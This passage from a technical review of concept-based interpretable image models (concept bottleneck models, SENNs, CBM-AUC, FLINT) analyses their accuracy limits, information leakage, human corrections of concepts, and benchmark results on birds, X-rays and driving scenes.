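The k concepts are linear functions of the input plus normal noise of variance σC², and the target is a linear function of the concepts plus normal noise of variance σY². For simplicity, the columns of B are perpendicular and of length 1, and b also has length 1.

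The standard model fits y directly to x by least squares. The independent bottleneck fits c to x on one dataset of n examples and y to c on another of the same size. Even a perfect model would have a mean squared error of σC² + σY² because of the noise, so the comparison concerns the excess error above that floor. As n goes to infinity,

excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d)σY² + σC²) / (σY² + σC²)

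With 1,000 input values, 10 concepts, σY² = 1 and σC² = 0.1, the bound is (0.01 × 1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.1) = 0.11 / 1.1 = 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error.

The standard model must estimate 1,000 coefficients from a target that contains both kinds of noise, while the bottleneck model estimates only 10 from that target. The bottleneck model also has to estimate 1,000 coefficients for each concept, but from much less noisy labels. If the concept noise is the larger of the two, with σC² = 1 and σY² = 0.1, the bound rises to 0.91 and the bottleneck model loses most of its advantage.

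The tenfold reduction in excess error reduces the total error much less. With an input variance of 1 and about 11,000 examples, the formulas in the proof give a total error of 1.21 for the standard model and 1.11 for the bottleneck, against a floor of 1.1. That is an 8% reduction in total error, and it shrinks further with more data.

The assumptions also rule out the case in which a bottleneck does worse. They make the target depend on the input only through the concepts, so the concept list is complete and the bound cannot exceed 1. The result may help to explain the X-rays, where the sequential CBM needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the black box trained on all of it, but it cannot explain the birds, where the bottleneck did worse. Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, later analysed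 three-layer linear networks and found that a bottleneck drastically changes how the error on new data behaves, while adding the concepts as extra outputs, as a multitask network does, leaves that behaviour unchanged.

### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

A bottleneck can also help when the test pictures differ from the training pictures. Koh and colleagues cut the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto pictures of places. During training, each species had its own kind of place, so a black-billed cuckoo might always appear on a forest path. For the test, they shuffled the pairings of species and places, so the cuckoo appeared in a coffee shop instead.

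The black box misclassified 62.7% of these test pictures, the joint and independent CBMs 48.2% each, and the sequential CBM 49.6%. Koh and colleagues' explanation is that species share attributes. Birds with black wings appeared against many backgrounds in training, so the background was a poor clue to "black wings" even though it was a perfect clue to the species.

The CBMs were only partly protected, as their concept error roughly doubled, to about 7%, and they still misclassified nearly half the birds. The joint model also lost the four-point lead it had over the independent one on ordinary photographs. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. Concepts that were themselves tied to the background, for instance, would not help.

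### Looking for clinical concepts in a SENN

Bone spurs and joint-space narrowing matter so much to the grade that a network might learn to represent them without any concept labels. Koh and colleagues tested this by fitting linear probes to the black box and to the SENN that they had trained on the same X-rays. The probes predicted the ten clinical concepts with an average error of 0.68 for both networks, compared with about 0.53 for the CBMs' concept scores. On the standardised scale used for the concepts, always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. The probes thus accounted for roughly half of the variation in the radiologists' ratings, and the CBMs for about 70%.

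These figures measure concept recovery, not task accuracy. A SENN could grade knees very well using ten learned quantities that no radiologist would recognise. The appendix describes the SENN's training, including its larger decoder and two training runs, but doesn't report how well it predicted the grade. The SENN also couldn't be run on CUB for lack of memory, so the 2020 paper contains no comparison of task accuracy between a SENN and a CBM.

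The result is also less damaging to the SENN than it first appears. A probe on the ten values of its concept layer recovered about as much clinical information as the best probe on the black box, which used the much larger full output of the last ResNet block. But the ten values lacked the one-to-one match with radiologists' concepts that a CBM gets from its labels.

### Correcting the concepts

The match lets a person intervene by correcting the predicted concepts. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the dataset's labels, as though an expert had supplied them. On the X-rays, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with those that had helped most on validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a drop far larger than any difference between the training schemes.

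Correcting the predicted attributes is more awkward for birds than for X-rays. In the sequential and joint models, f receives unbounded scores rather than probabilities, so there is no obvious number to enter for "present" or "absent". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each score in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They corrected attributes in groups, because someone who looks at a wing can answer every question about its colour at once. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups.

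On the X-rays, the independent CBM was slightly worse than the others without corrections but had the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected, because its f had learned from true concept values. Correcting concepts can make a joint model's predictions worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint model has learned to score "red breast" at 0.6 for cardinals and 0.9 for summer tanagers. Both scores count as "present", so its concept accuracy is perfect, but f uses the difference to tell the species apart. A birdwatcher who corrects a cardinal's score to 1 therefore pushes the prediction towards the tanager. Something similar probably happened in an X-ray model that Koh and colleagues trained with λ = 0.01, where correcting the concepts slightly increased the error.

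On the birds, giving f probabilities instead of raw scores partly fixed this. The joint model responded better to corrections, but its error without them rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. On the X-rays, corrections helped less when f was a single linear layer than when it was a small multi-layer network, even though the two were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

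The number of corrections needed depends heavily on which concepts are corrected first. Shin and colleagues needed 43 corrections to halve the species error on CUB when they chose concepts at random, but only 12 when they started with the most uncertain concepts, those with scores closest to 0.5. When they corrected whole groups of attributes at a time, they needed 11 of the 28 groups with random selection and 7 when they started with the most uncertain. Seven questions about one photograph is still a lot to ask of a birdwatcher.

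The simulated gains on CUB are also optimistic because the corrections come from labels assigned per species. The simulated expert in effect looks up the right species and reports what it usually looks like, so each correction passes on some information about the species that a person might not be able to get from the photograph. Real annotators are also often unsure, and *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) found that CBMs performed badly when the corrections reflected that uncertainty.

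### Tests with people

Koh and colleagues suggested that a radiologist working with a CBM might outperform either alone, but said that showing this would take careful human studies. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran two human studies for *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In one, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin lesions with a CBM as a second opinion. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a CBM that read the cards.

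Corrections did little to improve accuracy in either study. The dermatology participants who intervened were right 78.6% of the time, and those who did not were right 78.0% of the time. In the Blackjack study, showing people the concepts improved their play, but letting them change the concepts had no significant further effect. The corrections usually made the concept values more accurate, but the models' own predictions mostly did not improve, except in a Blackjack model that Furby and colleagues had deliberately made less accurate. These results contrast sharply with the simulations, but they are weak evidence against interventions because the groups were small and many people used the sliders to explore the model instead of correcting it.

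The studies in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* are much larger, with 705 participants after exclusions. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent or legitimate, a familiar task with rather subjective concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". In the second, 342 people sorted photographs of Le Conte's and Savannah sparrows, an unfamiliar task with concepts that are easier to see, such as a striped chest. The experimenters assigned each participant to one of four levels of support and gave them ten items to classify, chosen so that the CBM was right on eight and wrong on two.

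| Support from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, participants did better with any of the three kinds of support than alone, and the three did not differ significantly. But the concepts helped people avoid repeating the model's mistakes. On emails that the CBM misclassified, participants who saw the label and fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

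For sparrows, people did better with either version that showed concepts than they did alone, while the label by itself gave no significant improvement. This does not show that concepts added anything to the label, because the direct comparison between those groups was not significant. The difference became significant only when the experimenters excluded the 30 of 86 people who could change concepts but never did. The rest reached 86%, compared with 79% for the label-only group, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). People who choose to use a tool may also be more careful in general, so this is weak evidence that interventions help. The paper counters that the same exclusion made no comparable difference for emails, which suggests that motivation does not fully explain the result.

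Participants mostly used the corrections as intended. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. They classified 88% of the birds correctly when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. For emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, and intervening made no difference to accuracy.

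The sparrow study has some weaknesses. The experimenters excluded 209 of 551 recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those failures were in the group without support. They assigned the first 400 recruits at random and later ones to whichever groups were short of people, although the results were the same for the first 400 alone. The feature called "crested head" on screen came from a detector trained on CUB's label "brown crown", so someone who looked for a crest and corrected the model was changing the value of a different attribute. The detector also found only 30% of the crowns that CUB labels as brown.

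Seeing how the model worked did not make people trust it more. Among participants who could change concepts, those who did so rated the CBM lower than the label-only group did on whether it could outperform a novice. The groups did not differ significantly on the other measures of trust. An exploratory analysis of the sparrow data still suggests a reason to let people correct concepts. As the number of wrong concepts rose, people who could only view them tended to reject the model's correct answers more often, while people who could fix them did not.

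## What happens when concept labels are removed

When a CBM is trained on all 112 bird attributes, most of its mistakes come from predicting attributes incorrectly from the photographs. If a project labels only a few concepts, some classes may also have the same values for all of them, which leaves the model unable to tell those classes apart.

### A limit set by the concept list

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of four species and labels for two concepts.

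| Species | Red breast | Crested head |
|---|---|---|
| Northern cardinal | 1 | 1 |
| Blue jay | 0 | 1 |
| Summer tanager | 1 | 0 |
| Scarlet tanager | 1 | 0 |

Male scarlet tanagers have black wings and male summer tanagers have red ones, but the list has no label for wings. A classifier that receives only these two values can identify every cardinal and jay, but it must give all the tanagers the same answer and will be wrong about half of them. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1/4 + 1/4 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 75%, however much data it trains on.

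In general, the best answer for a set of concept values c is the class that is most common among inputs with those values. That answer is right with probability max P(y|c), the largest of the class probabilities given c. Averaging over all inputs gives the limit:

highest possible accuracy = E[max P(y|c)]

If every member of a class has the same concept values and the classes are equally common, the limit on accuracy is the number of distinct sets of values divided by the number of classes. In the example, this limit is 3/4.

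In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the true values of shortened concept lists, and their results fit the formula well. One of their datasets, a version of dSprites, has eight classes of simple drawn shapes. Squares and ellipses are divided into four classes by size and rotation, and hearts into another four by position. Without the two position labels, a classifier can still classify the squares and ellipses, which make up two-thirds of the pictures, but has a one-in-four chance with each heart. Its accuracy is therefore limited to 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/4) = 75%, and the trained classifier reached 74.9%. On CUB, accuracy fell from 100% with all 112 attributes to 83.6% with 22, about the accuracy expected if the 200 species had only 167 distinct profiles.

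A missing concept lowers accuracy less if the remaining ones are correlated with it. *Concept frustration* (2026) derives the accuracy limit for a label that depends on whether a score is above zero, where the score is a weighted sum of known and unknown concepts plus noise, all normally distributed. The best possible CBM weights each known concept for both its own effect and the information it gives about the unknown ones. Its accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π, where r is the share of the score's variance that the known concepts explain. If they explain half of it, the limit is again 75%, and if they explain 90%, it is about 90%.

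Interventions cannot raise this limit, because nobody can correct a concept that is not on the list. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a test on synthetic robot data in which a black box reached 88% accuracy. Even after the experimenters corrected every concept, a CBM with an incomplete concept list was about 2 points less accurate than the black box, while a CBM with the full list was more accurate. Almost all of the loss was on robots affected by the gap in the list. The CBM with the incomplete list classified 77% of these correctly, compared with 91% for the one with the full list. On the other robots, the two reached 92% and 93%.

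### Getting past the limit through the scores

This limit applies only to classifiers that receive true concept values. A CBM computes its scores from the photograph, which also shows the wings, so the scores can depend on them too. Suppose it gives "red breast" a score of 0.95 for cardinals and summer tanagers, 0.85 for scarlet tanagers and 0 for jays. With a cut-off of 0.5, all of these are correct and concept accuracy is perfect. But the final layer can compute 100 × score − 90, which is 5 for a summer tanager and −5 for a scarlet one. The model can now identify all four species, but its explanation mentions only breasts and crests, so a reader wouldn't know that it also used the wings.

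This is leakage. Parisini and colleagues define it with mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Identifying one of four equally common species takes 2 bits. The true value of "red breast" only separates jays from the rest, which supplies 0.81 bits. The scores above have three levels and supply 1.5 bits, so 0.69 bits have leaked. Dividing by the 2 bits needed gives 0.34, which is the concept's leakage score. In symbols, a concept leaks class information when

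I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

where Ĉ is the predicted score, C the true concept value and Y the class. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses the same inequality. Both papers also recognise leakage between concepts, in which the score for one concept reveals more about another than its true value would. The measure is a net one, so a detector that often misses red breasts could leak some information about the wings and still have a leakage score of zero.

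*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage more cleanly by testing CBMs on artificial data in which the concept labels carry no information about the class. Models with graded scores still classified accurately, which they could only do through leakage. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy to near 0.5, as expected when the concepts are uninformative.

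True concept values carry some class information, so a test for leakage has to compare the predicted values with them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one linear classifier on the true values and another on the predicted ones, and counts any advantage of the second classifier as leakage.

Shortening the concept list makes leakage worse. Parisini and colleagues jointly trained CBMs on five datasets with three settings of λ, the weight on concept errors, and found more leakage with the shortened list in 14 of the 15 cases. Task accuracy fell at high λ, but at low λ it stayed about as high as with the full list, even with many labels removed, because enough information leaked to make up for them.

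### Getting past the limit through the weights

A SENN can tell the tanagers apart even if its concept values are exactly 1 and 0 for both. Its relevance network receives the whole image, so it can give "red breast" a relevance of 5 for "scarlet tanager" when the wings are black and 1 when they are red, and the reverse for "summer tanager". The explanation for a scarlet tanager is then that its red breast counts strongly in favour of that species, with no mention of wings.

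The SENN's stability condition, which limits how fast relevance scores can change relative to the concepts, restricts this less than one might expect. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first considered a global version with a single constant L for every pair of inputs, near or far:

‖θ(x) − θ(y)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(y)‖

Under this rule, two pictures with the same concept values must have the same relevance scores. The output would then depend on the concept values alone, and the 75% limit would apply again. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought a uniform bound might be too restrictive for real data, so they required only the local condition.

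The local version constrains distant pictures only through the pictures between them. For example, gradually darkening the wings in a picture of a summer tanager turns it into a scarlet tanager. If the concept values stay at 1 and 0 throughout, the relevance scores cannot change, so both birds have the same scores. But if the value for "red breast" dips to 0.9 halfway and then returns to 1, it has changed by a total of 0.2, and the relevance scores can change by up to 0.2 × L. With L = 20, that is enough to raise the relevance for "scarlet tanager" from 1 to 5, and the condition sets no upper limit on L.

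Training enforces even less than this, because the stability penalty ignores whatever happens between the training pictures.

Variable weights can also help when the concept list is complete. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of a class whose members have exactly one of two concepts. No fixed weighted sum of the two concepts can pick out this class, but a sum with variable weights can if each concept's weight drops to zero whenever the other is present. So when a model with variable weights beats a CBM with a linear final layer, the cause may be the linear layer rather than an incomplete concept list.

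### A SENN for large photographs

Sawada and Nakamura combined both designs in one model that learns some of its concepts from labels and others without them. They first had to make the SENN small enough to train on large photographs, so they changed the stability penalty and replaced the decoder.

In their modified SENN, the concept encoder and the relevance network share a pretrained backbone, and each adds only a few layers of its own. If z is the list of features from the backbone, the penalty becomes

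‖∇f(z) − θᵀJₕ(z)‖

with every derivative taken with respect to z instead of the pixels. For 256 concepts and a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the Jacobian shrinks from about 38.5 million entries to about 524,000, since Inception produces only 2,048 features.

Penalizing the mismatch at the features gives weaker control over the mismatch at the image. By the chain rule, the image-level mismatch equals the feature-level mismatch multiplied by the backbone's Jacobian. If small changes in the pixels cause large changes in the backbone's features, a small mismatch at the features can become a large one at the image.

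Sawada and Nakamura replaced the decoder with a discriminator, a three-layer network that receives a set of concept values and a set of backbone features. It learns to output 1 if both come from the same picture and 0 if they come from different ones, so the concepts have to retain enough about each picture to match it with its features. This takes much less computation than redrawing the picture, but it also requires less information in the concepts, which need only distinguish one picture from another. In *C-SENN*, a follow-up, they attribute the difficulty of interpreting the modified SENN's concepts partly to the discriminator.

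The model also drops the sparsity penalty. Instead, it keeps the largest unsupervised concept values for each picture and sets the rest to zero. On CUB, it zeroes half of the values.

### Adding unsupervised concepts to a CBM

The combined model is called CBM-AUC, short for "concept bottleneck model with additional unsupervised concepts". It puts supervised and unsupervised concepts in one list and weights them all with relevance scores, as a SENN does. Its training loss is the modified SENN's loss plus a CBM's concept loss for the labelled concepts. It can therefore exceed the limit through both extra concepts and variable weights.

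Sawada and Nakamura compared the models on CUB, with Inception as the backbone. The ranges in the table extend two standard deviations either side of the average over three training runs.

| Model | Supervised concepts | Unsupervised concepts | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 112 | 0 | 0.199 ± 0.006 | 0.031 ± 0.000 |
| Modified SENN | 0 | 256 | 0.191 ± 0.003 | 0.053 ± 0.004 (probe) |
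| CBM-AUC | 112 | 144 | 0.177 ± 0.009 | 0.028 ± 0.001 |
| Smaller CBM-AUC | 112 | 16 | 0.183 ± 0.003 | 0.028 ± 0.001 |

The modified SENN is 0.8 points more accurate than the CBM, but it has more than twice as many concepts, and their ranges overlap slightly. With only three runs each, the difference is too small to rank them. The full CBM-AUC makes 11% fewer errors than the CBM, and its range does not quite overlap the other two. Its error is close to the 17.5% that Koh and colleagues reported for their black box in 2020, although Sawada and Nakamura did not train a black box on CUB. The CBM's figures are identical to those for joint training in the 2020 paper and may have been taken from it. If so, the models differ in tuning as well as in design.

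The error is 1.6 points lower with 16 unsupervised concepts and 2.2 points lower with 144. Sawada and Nakamura take this as evidence that even a few unsupervised concepts matter. It could equally mean that the variable weights cause most of the improvement, since the smaller model has those too. Their experiments did not include a model with fixed weights and extra concepts, or one with variable weights and no extra concepts, so the results cannot separate the two effects.

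The concept errors are harder to interpret. The modified SENN was trained without attribute labels, and a linear probe predicted the attributes from all 256 of its concepts together with an error of 0.053. CUB's labels are the same for every bird of a species, so a concept layer that identifies the species also determines all 112 attributes, and the probe may have found little beyond the species. The paper also describes the measure as root mean square error, but the CBM's 0.031 matches the share of wrong labels in the 2020 paper, so the columns may not use the same unit throughout.

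### Swapping labelled concepts for unlabelled ones

Sawada and Nakamura then removed supervised concepts at random. In CBM-AUC, they replaced each one with an unsupervised concept, which kept the total at 112, but in the CBM they did not replace them. As they removed more supervised concepts, the CBM's species accuracy fell sharply, while CBM-AUC's barely changed, even when it had no supervised concepts left and was a modified SENN with 112 concepts.

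They also checked whether the new concepts had taken over the meanings of the old ones. For each labelled attribute, they found the model's most strongly correlated concept and squared the correlation, then averaged the squares across attributes. This average would have stayed high if CBM-AUC had rediscovered attributes such as "red breast" after losing their labels, but it fell about as much as the CBM's did. The unsupervised concepts made up for the lost accuracy without recovering the lost attributes. As more labels were removed, a birdwatcher would therefore have fewer concepts to check or correct, even though accuracy stayed the same.

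A later experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga also supports the main result. It kept 22 of the 112 attributes and compared an independently trained CBM with a hybrid that had 500 additional unsupervised units. Both used a ResNet-18 backbone and a linear final layer with fixed weights, which removes the doubt about whether variable weights affected the result. The CBM identified 47.6% of the birds correctly and the hybrid 73.3%, though they detected the 22 attributes almost equally well. The hybrid's training also included an extra loss for species errors made after every labelled concept had been corrected, which was meant to keep it responsive to interventions.

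The missing labels explain only part of the CBM's low score. Parisini and colleagues' classifier reached 83.6% when given the true values of 22 attributes, probably the same ones. The CBM scored 36 points lower because it had to detect them in photographs. Removing labels lowers the accuracy possible with perfect detection, and it also means that each detection error does more harm. A model with 112 attributes that misreads the breast can often still recognise the species from the wings, bill and tail, but a model with 22 has far fewer other attributes to use.

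The comparison also favours the hybrid because an independently trained final layer has little chance to learn from leaked information. Espinosa Zarlenga found that CBMs trained this way lose more accuracy than others as concepts are removed. A jointly trained CBM would probably have narrowed the gap, but by using leaked information. Concept embeddings, which represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score, can also keep accuracy up when labels are missing.

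Debot and Marra measure how much a model relies on its unnamed parts, or side channel, by replacing the side channel's output with a value that does not depend on the picture and counting how often the prediction stays the same. They class both the unsupervised concepts and the variable weights of CBM-AUC as a side channel, though they did not test that model. The models they tested relied heavily on their side channels when trained only for accuracy, in some cases even when the concepts were sufficient for the task.

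Some of this reliance on side channels is avoidable. Debot and Marra trained a linear model to predict whether celebrities in photographs were young, using labelled facial attributes and a side channel. Penalizing use of the side channel shifted most of the weight to labelled attributes such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. On a task that a linear layer could not solve from the concepts, the same kind of model could not be accurate while relying on its concepts.

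### The reverse result on driving scenes

The CBM did much better than the modified SENN on BDD-OIA, a set of street scenes filmed from cars. Models must predict which of four actions are possible in a scene, and more than one can be. The 21 concepts include "traffic light is green" and "obstacle: car". Sawada and Nakamura used the object detector Faster R-CNN, frozen, as the backbone. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted actions that are possible with the share of possible actions that the model predicts.

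| Model | Forward | Stop | Right | Left | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.795 | 0.732 | 0.431 | 0.483 | 0.610 |
| Modified SENN | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.339 | 0.385 | 0.539 |
| CBM-AUC | 0.803 | 0.751 | 0.525 | 0.551 | 0.658 |

The paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between training runs, but the 7-point gap between the CBM and the modified SENN is unlikely to be due to chance. The two models are level on "stop", and the CBM is 9 or 10 points ahead on each of the other actions.

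One likely explanation is that the driving concepts are close to being reasons for the actions. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) lists them by action and uses rules to derive actions from them. A green light directly affects whether a car can go forward, whereas a red breast only narrows down the species. The concept labels may also give the model more new information for driving than on CUB, where each training picture comes with one of 200 species names that already indicate a lot about the bird's appearance. The four driving actions indicate much less about a street scene, so a model without concept labels has little to learn from.

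The size of the concept layer probably matters too. On CUB, the modified SENN had 256 concepts, about half of which could be active at once, while the CBM had 112. On the driving scenes, Sawada and Nakamura set the total at 30 and let only seven unsupervised concepts be active for each picture. The SENN therefore had much more capacity than the CBM on CUB, but little or no more on the driving scenes.

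These results do not show that concept layers improve driving decisions in general. *C-SENN* reports a mean F1 of only 0.367 for a plain network without a concept layer, which makes every concept model look good by comparison. But the modified SENN had no concept labels either and still scored 0.539, so the plain network was probably a weak baseline. Models that predict actions and concepts side by side, with no bottleneck, scored 0.392 with features of the whole scene and 0.718 when they also used features of individual objects. Sawada and Nakamura caution against comparing these scores directly with those of their own models, but 0.718 is well above CBM-AUC's 0.658.

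The backbone made more difference than the choice between the three designs. When Sawada and Nakamura replaced Faster R-CNN with Inception, CBM-AUC's mean F1 dropped from 0.658 to 0.485, below the modified SENN's score with the original backbone. Unsupervised concepts can also score higher than supervised ones. The contrastive version in *C-SENN*, which also trains without concept labels, reached 0.618, slightly above the CBM.

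The concept scores on BDD-OIA also support the doubt about the probe on CUB. The mean F1 for the labelled concepts was 0.292 for the CBM and 0.342 for CBM-AUC, but only 0.098 for the modified SENN. A probe cannot infer from the fact that a car can go forward whether the light is green or the road is simply clear, so the SENN's concepts could not predict the labels merely by encoding the answer.

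## Models that explain alongside the prediction

Every model so far computes its answer at least partly from its concepts, so weak concepts can lower its accuracy. Another group of models avoids this by computing the label without the concepts. An ordinary network classifies the picture, while a small concept module uses the outputs of the network's hidden layers to produce the explanation. Both are trained at the same time.

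Given the photograph of a cardinal, the network (the predictor) returns "cardinal" as a black box would. The module (the explainer) computes concept values from the same features, multiplies them by fixed weights and adds up the results, as a CBM with a linear final layer does. If training has gone well, the explainer's highest total is also for "cardinal", and the user sees the predictor's answer next to the explainer's sum.

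### Training a predictor and an explainer together

*Inducing Semantic Grouping of Latent Concepts for Explanations* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) used a modified SENN, which still predicted through its concepts. The published version, *A Framework for Learning Ante Hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2022), dropped the relevance network and made the prediction in a separate branch.

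The published model passes the picture through a ResNet-18 backbone, which feeds two branches. One is the usual classifier. In the other, a single layer turns the backbone's features into concept values, and another single layer turns those into class scores. Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

classification loss + reconstruction error + fidelity loss + concept-label error

The classification loss applies to the predictor. The reconstruction error comes from a decoder, as in a SENN. The fidelity loss is the squared difference between the class scores of the two branches, so the explainer learns to imitate the predictor. The last term, which is optional, moves the concept values closer to human labels, and its weight is zero when there are none. As a substitute for labels, Sarkar and colleagues also tried rotating each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and training the concepts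 so that the angle could be predicted from them.

Because the branches share a backbone, the explanation losses also shape the features that the predictor uses. The concepts can therefore affect accuracy, but only during training. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 6.9 seconds with this design, compared with 11.3 for a SENN and 4.2 for a CBM.

### Concepts that are few but varied

Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, built a similar model called FLINT. Its explainer reads one or two of the predictor's later hidden layers and computes between 24 and 36 concepts in the main experiments. The training loss is

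prediction loss + β × output fidelity + γ × input fidelity + δ × conciseness and diversity

Output fidelity measures how far the explainer's class probabilities are from the predictor's, and input fidelity is again a decoder's reconstruction error. The last term, which is new, encourages the model to use few concepts for each picture (conciseness) but different concepts for different pictures (diversity).

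FLINT uses entropy to encourage each picture to use few concepts and the batch as a whole to use many. It converts the concept values v₁ to vₖ into shares, pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σ exp(vⱼ), and computes their entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is low when one concept dominates and highest when all are equal. With four concepts, a picture with the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 has an entropy of 0.26, and one with the values 1, 1, 1 and 1 has the maximum, 1.39. Training lowers the entropy of each picture to make its explanation concise. It also raises the entropy of the batch average, because otherwise every picture could have the values 4, 0, 0 and 0, leaving three concepts unused. Both goals are met if a quarter of the pictures use each concept with a value of 4, since the average is then 1, 1, 1 and 1. A further penalty keeps the values from growing too large.

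Parekh and colleagues hoped that diversity would also stop each concept from standing for one class. The entropy terms can't ensure this. With four equally common classes, for example, one concept per class would satisfy them fully. Something similar happened when the explainer took its input from the last block of a ResNet: only one concept responded to each picture, and each concept belonged to a single class. Parekh and colleagues switched to two earlier blocks and kept the weight on the entropy terms low.

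Sarkar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model has the same weakness. They used ten concepts for ten classes and observed that each concept captured features of a single class, such as cats or frogs, so a high score for the "cat" concept adds little to the label "cat".

### Where the headline accuracy comes from

Sarkar and colleagues compared their model with a SENN and a CBM on four datasets. ImageNet has more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes, and AwA2 has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have no concept labels, so a CBM can't be trained on them. The table gives task accuracy in per cent. "Concepts only" is the accuracy of the explainer's own predictions.

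| Dataset | SENN | CBM | Predictor, no concept labels | Concepts only, no concept labels | Predictor, with concept labels | Concepts only, with concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.50 | – | 91.68 | 90.86 | – | – |
| ImageNet | 58.55 | – | 65.09 | 59.73 | – | – |
| AwA2 | 76.41 | 81.61 | 81.04 | 79.29 | 85.70 | 83.30 |
| Birds | 58.81 | 64.17 | 63.05 | 61.49 | 65.28 | 62.59 |

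*A Framework for Learning Ante Hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* uses the predictor's scores for its main comparison. On those scores, the new model beats the SENN throughout and, when given concept labels, also beats the CBM. But the predictor is a ResNet-18 that, as the paper notes, doesn't use the concepts to reach its answer, while the SENN and the CBM must use theirs. The fair comparison is with the new model's concepts-only scores, which the paper lists separately as a measure of "faithfulness".

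The advantage mostly shrinks when the model predicts from its concepts alone. On ImageNet, its lead over the SENN falls from 6.5 points to 1.2, or perhaps to 0.2, because another table in the paper lists the concepts-only score as 58.73. On birds, the version with concept labels drops to 1.6 points below the CBM, but on AwA2 it still leads by 1.7 points. On CIFAR-10, the concepts alone still beat the SENN by more than 6 points.

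The model may have fallen short on birds because its concept branch also had to imitate the predictor and help redraw the picture. Worse concept values are a less likely reason, since its concepts were slightly closer to the human labels than the CBM's were. Without concept labels, adding the rotation task raised the concepts-only score on birds from 61.49% to 61.81% but lowered the predictor's from 63.05% to 61.93%.

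The paper describes the model's accuracy as competitive with standard classifiers, but the comparison doesn't include a plain ResNet-18 trained without a concept module, so readers can't tell whether the explanation losses reduce accuracy. They may reduce it slightly on CIFAR-10, where the model did slightly better without its decoder.

The bird scores, including the CBM's 64.17%, also cannot be compared with the CUB scores in earlier sections, such as the roughly 80% that Koh and colleagues' joint CBM reached. The paper describes 6,033 photographs with 312 attributes and cites the 2010 edition of the Caltech collection, whereas CUB is the 2011 edition and has almost twice as many photographs.

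Even the SENN baseline may be unreliable. Sarkar and colleagues' 2021 SENN variant, also on a ResNet-18, classified 25.9% of the AwA2 photographs correctly, about 50 points below the SENN in the published table. A gap that large probably comes from how the models were trained.

### FLINT against its own black box

Parekh and colleagues did include the missing baseline, training the same predictor with and without the explanation losses on four sets of small images: the MNIST digits, FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of the QuickDraw sketches. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over four runs, except those for the prototype network, which come from its own paper.

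| Dataset | Black box | FLINT predictor | FLINT explainer | SENN | Prototype network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.4 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 84.2 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 77.8 | – |
| QuickDraw | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.5 | – |

The FLINT predictor matched the black box on all four datasets, to within the variation between runs, so training it alongside an explainer did not measurably reduce its accuracy. Single runs on harder data gave the same result. On CUB, with full photographs and a ResNet-18, the black box reached 71.3% and the predictor 71.0%.

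Predicting through the concepts lowers accuracy more, though the amount varies by dataset. The explainer's accuracy is 3.6 points below the black box's on FashionMNIST, less than a point below on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and level with it on QuickDraw. The prototype network, which has to use its prototypes to predict, comes close to the black box's accuracy on FashionMNIST and slightly exceeds it on MNIST.

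The SENN is much less accurate than FLINT on CIFAR-10 partly because the two models used different backbones. Parekh and colleagues gave the SENN a VGG-style network, following its original paper, and gave FLINT a ResNet-18. On FashionMNIST, where both used a LeNet-style network, FLINT's explainer was still 2.6 points more accurate than the SENN.

### When the two parts disagree

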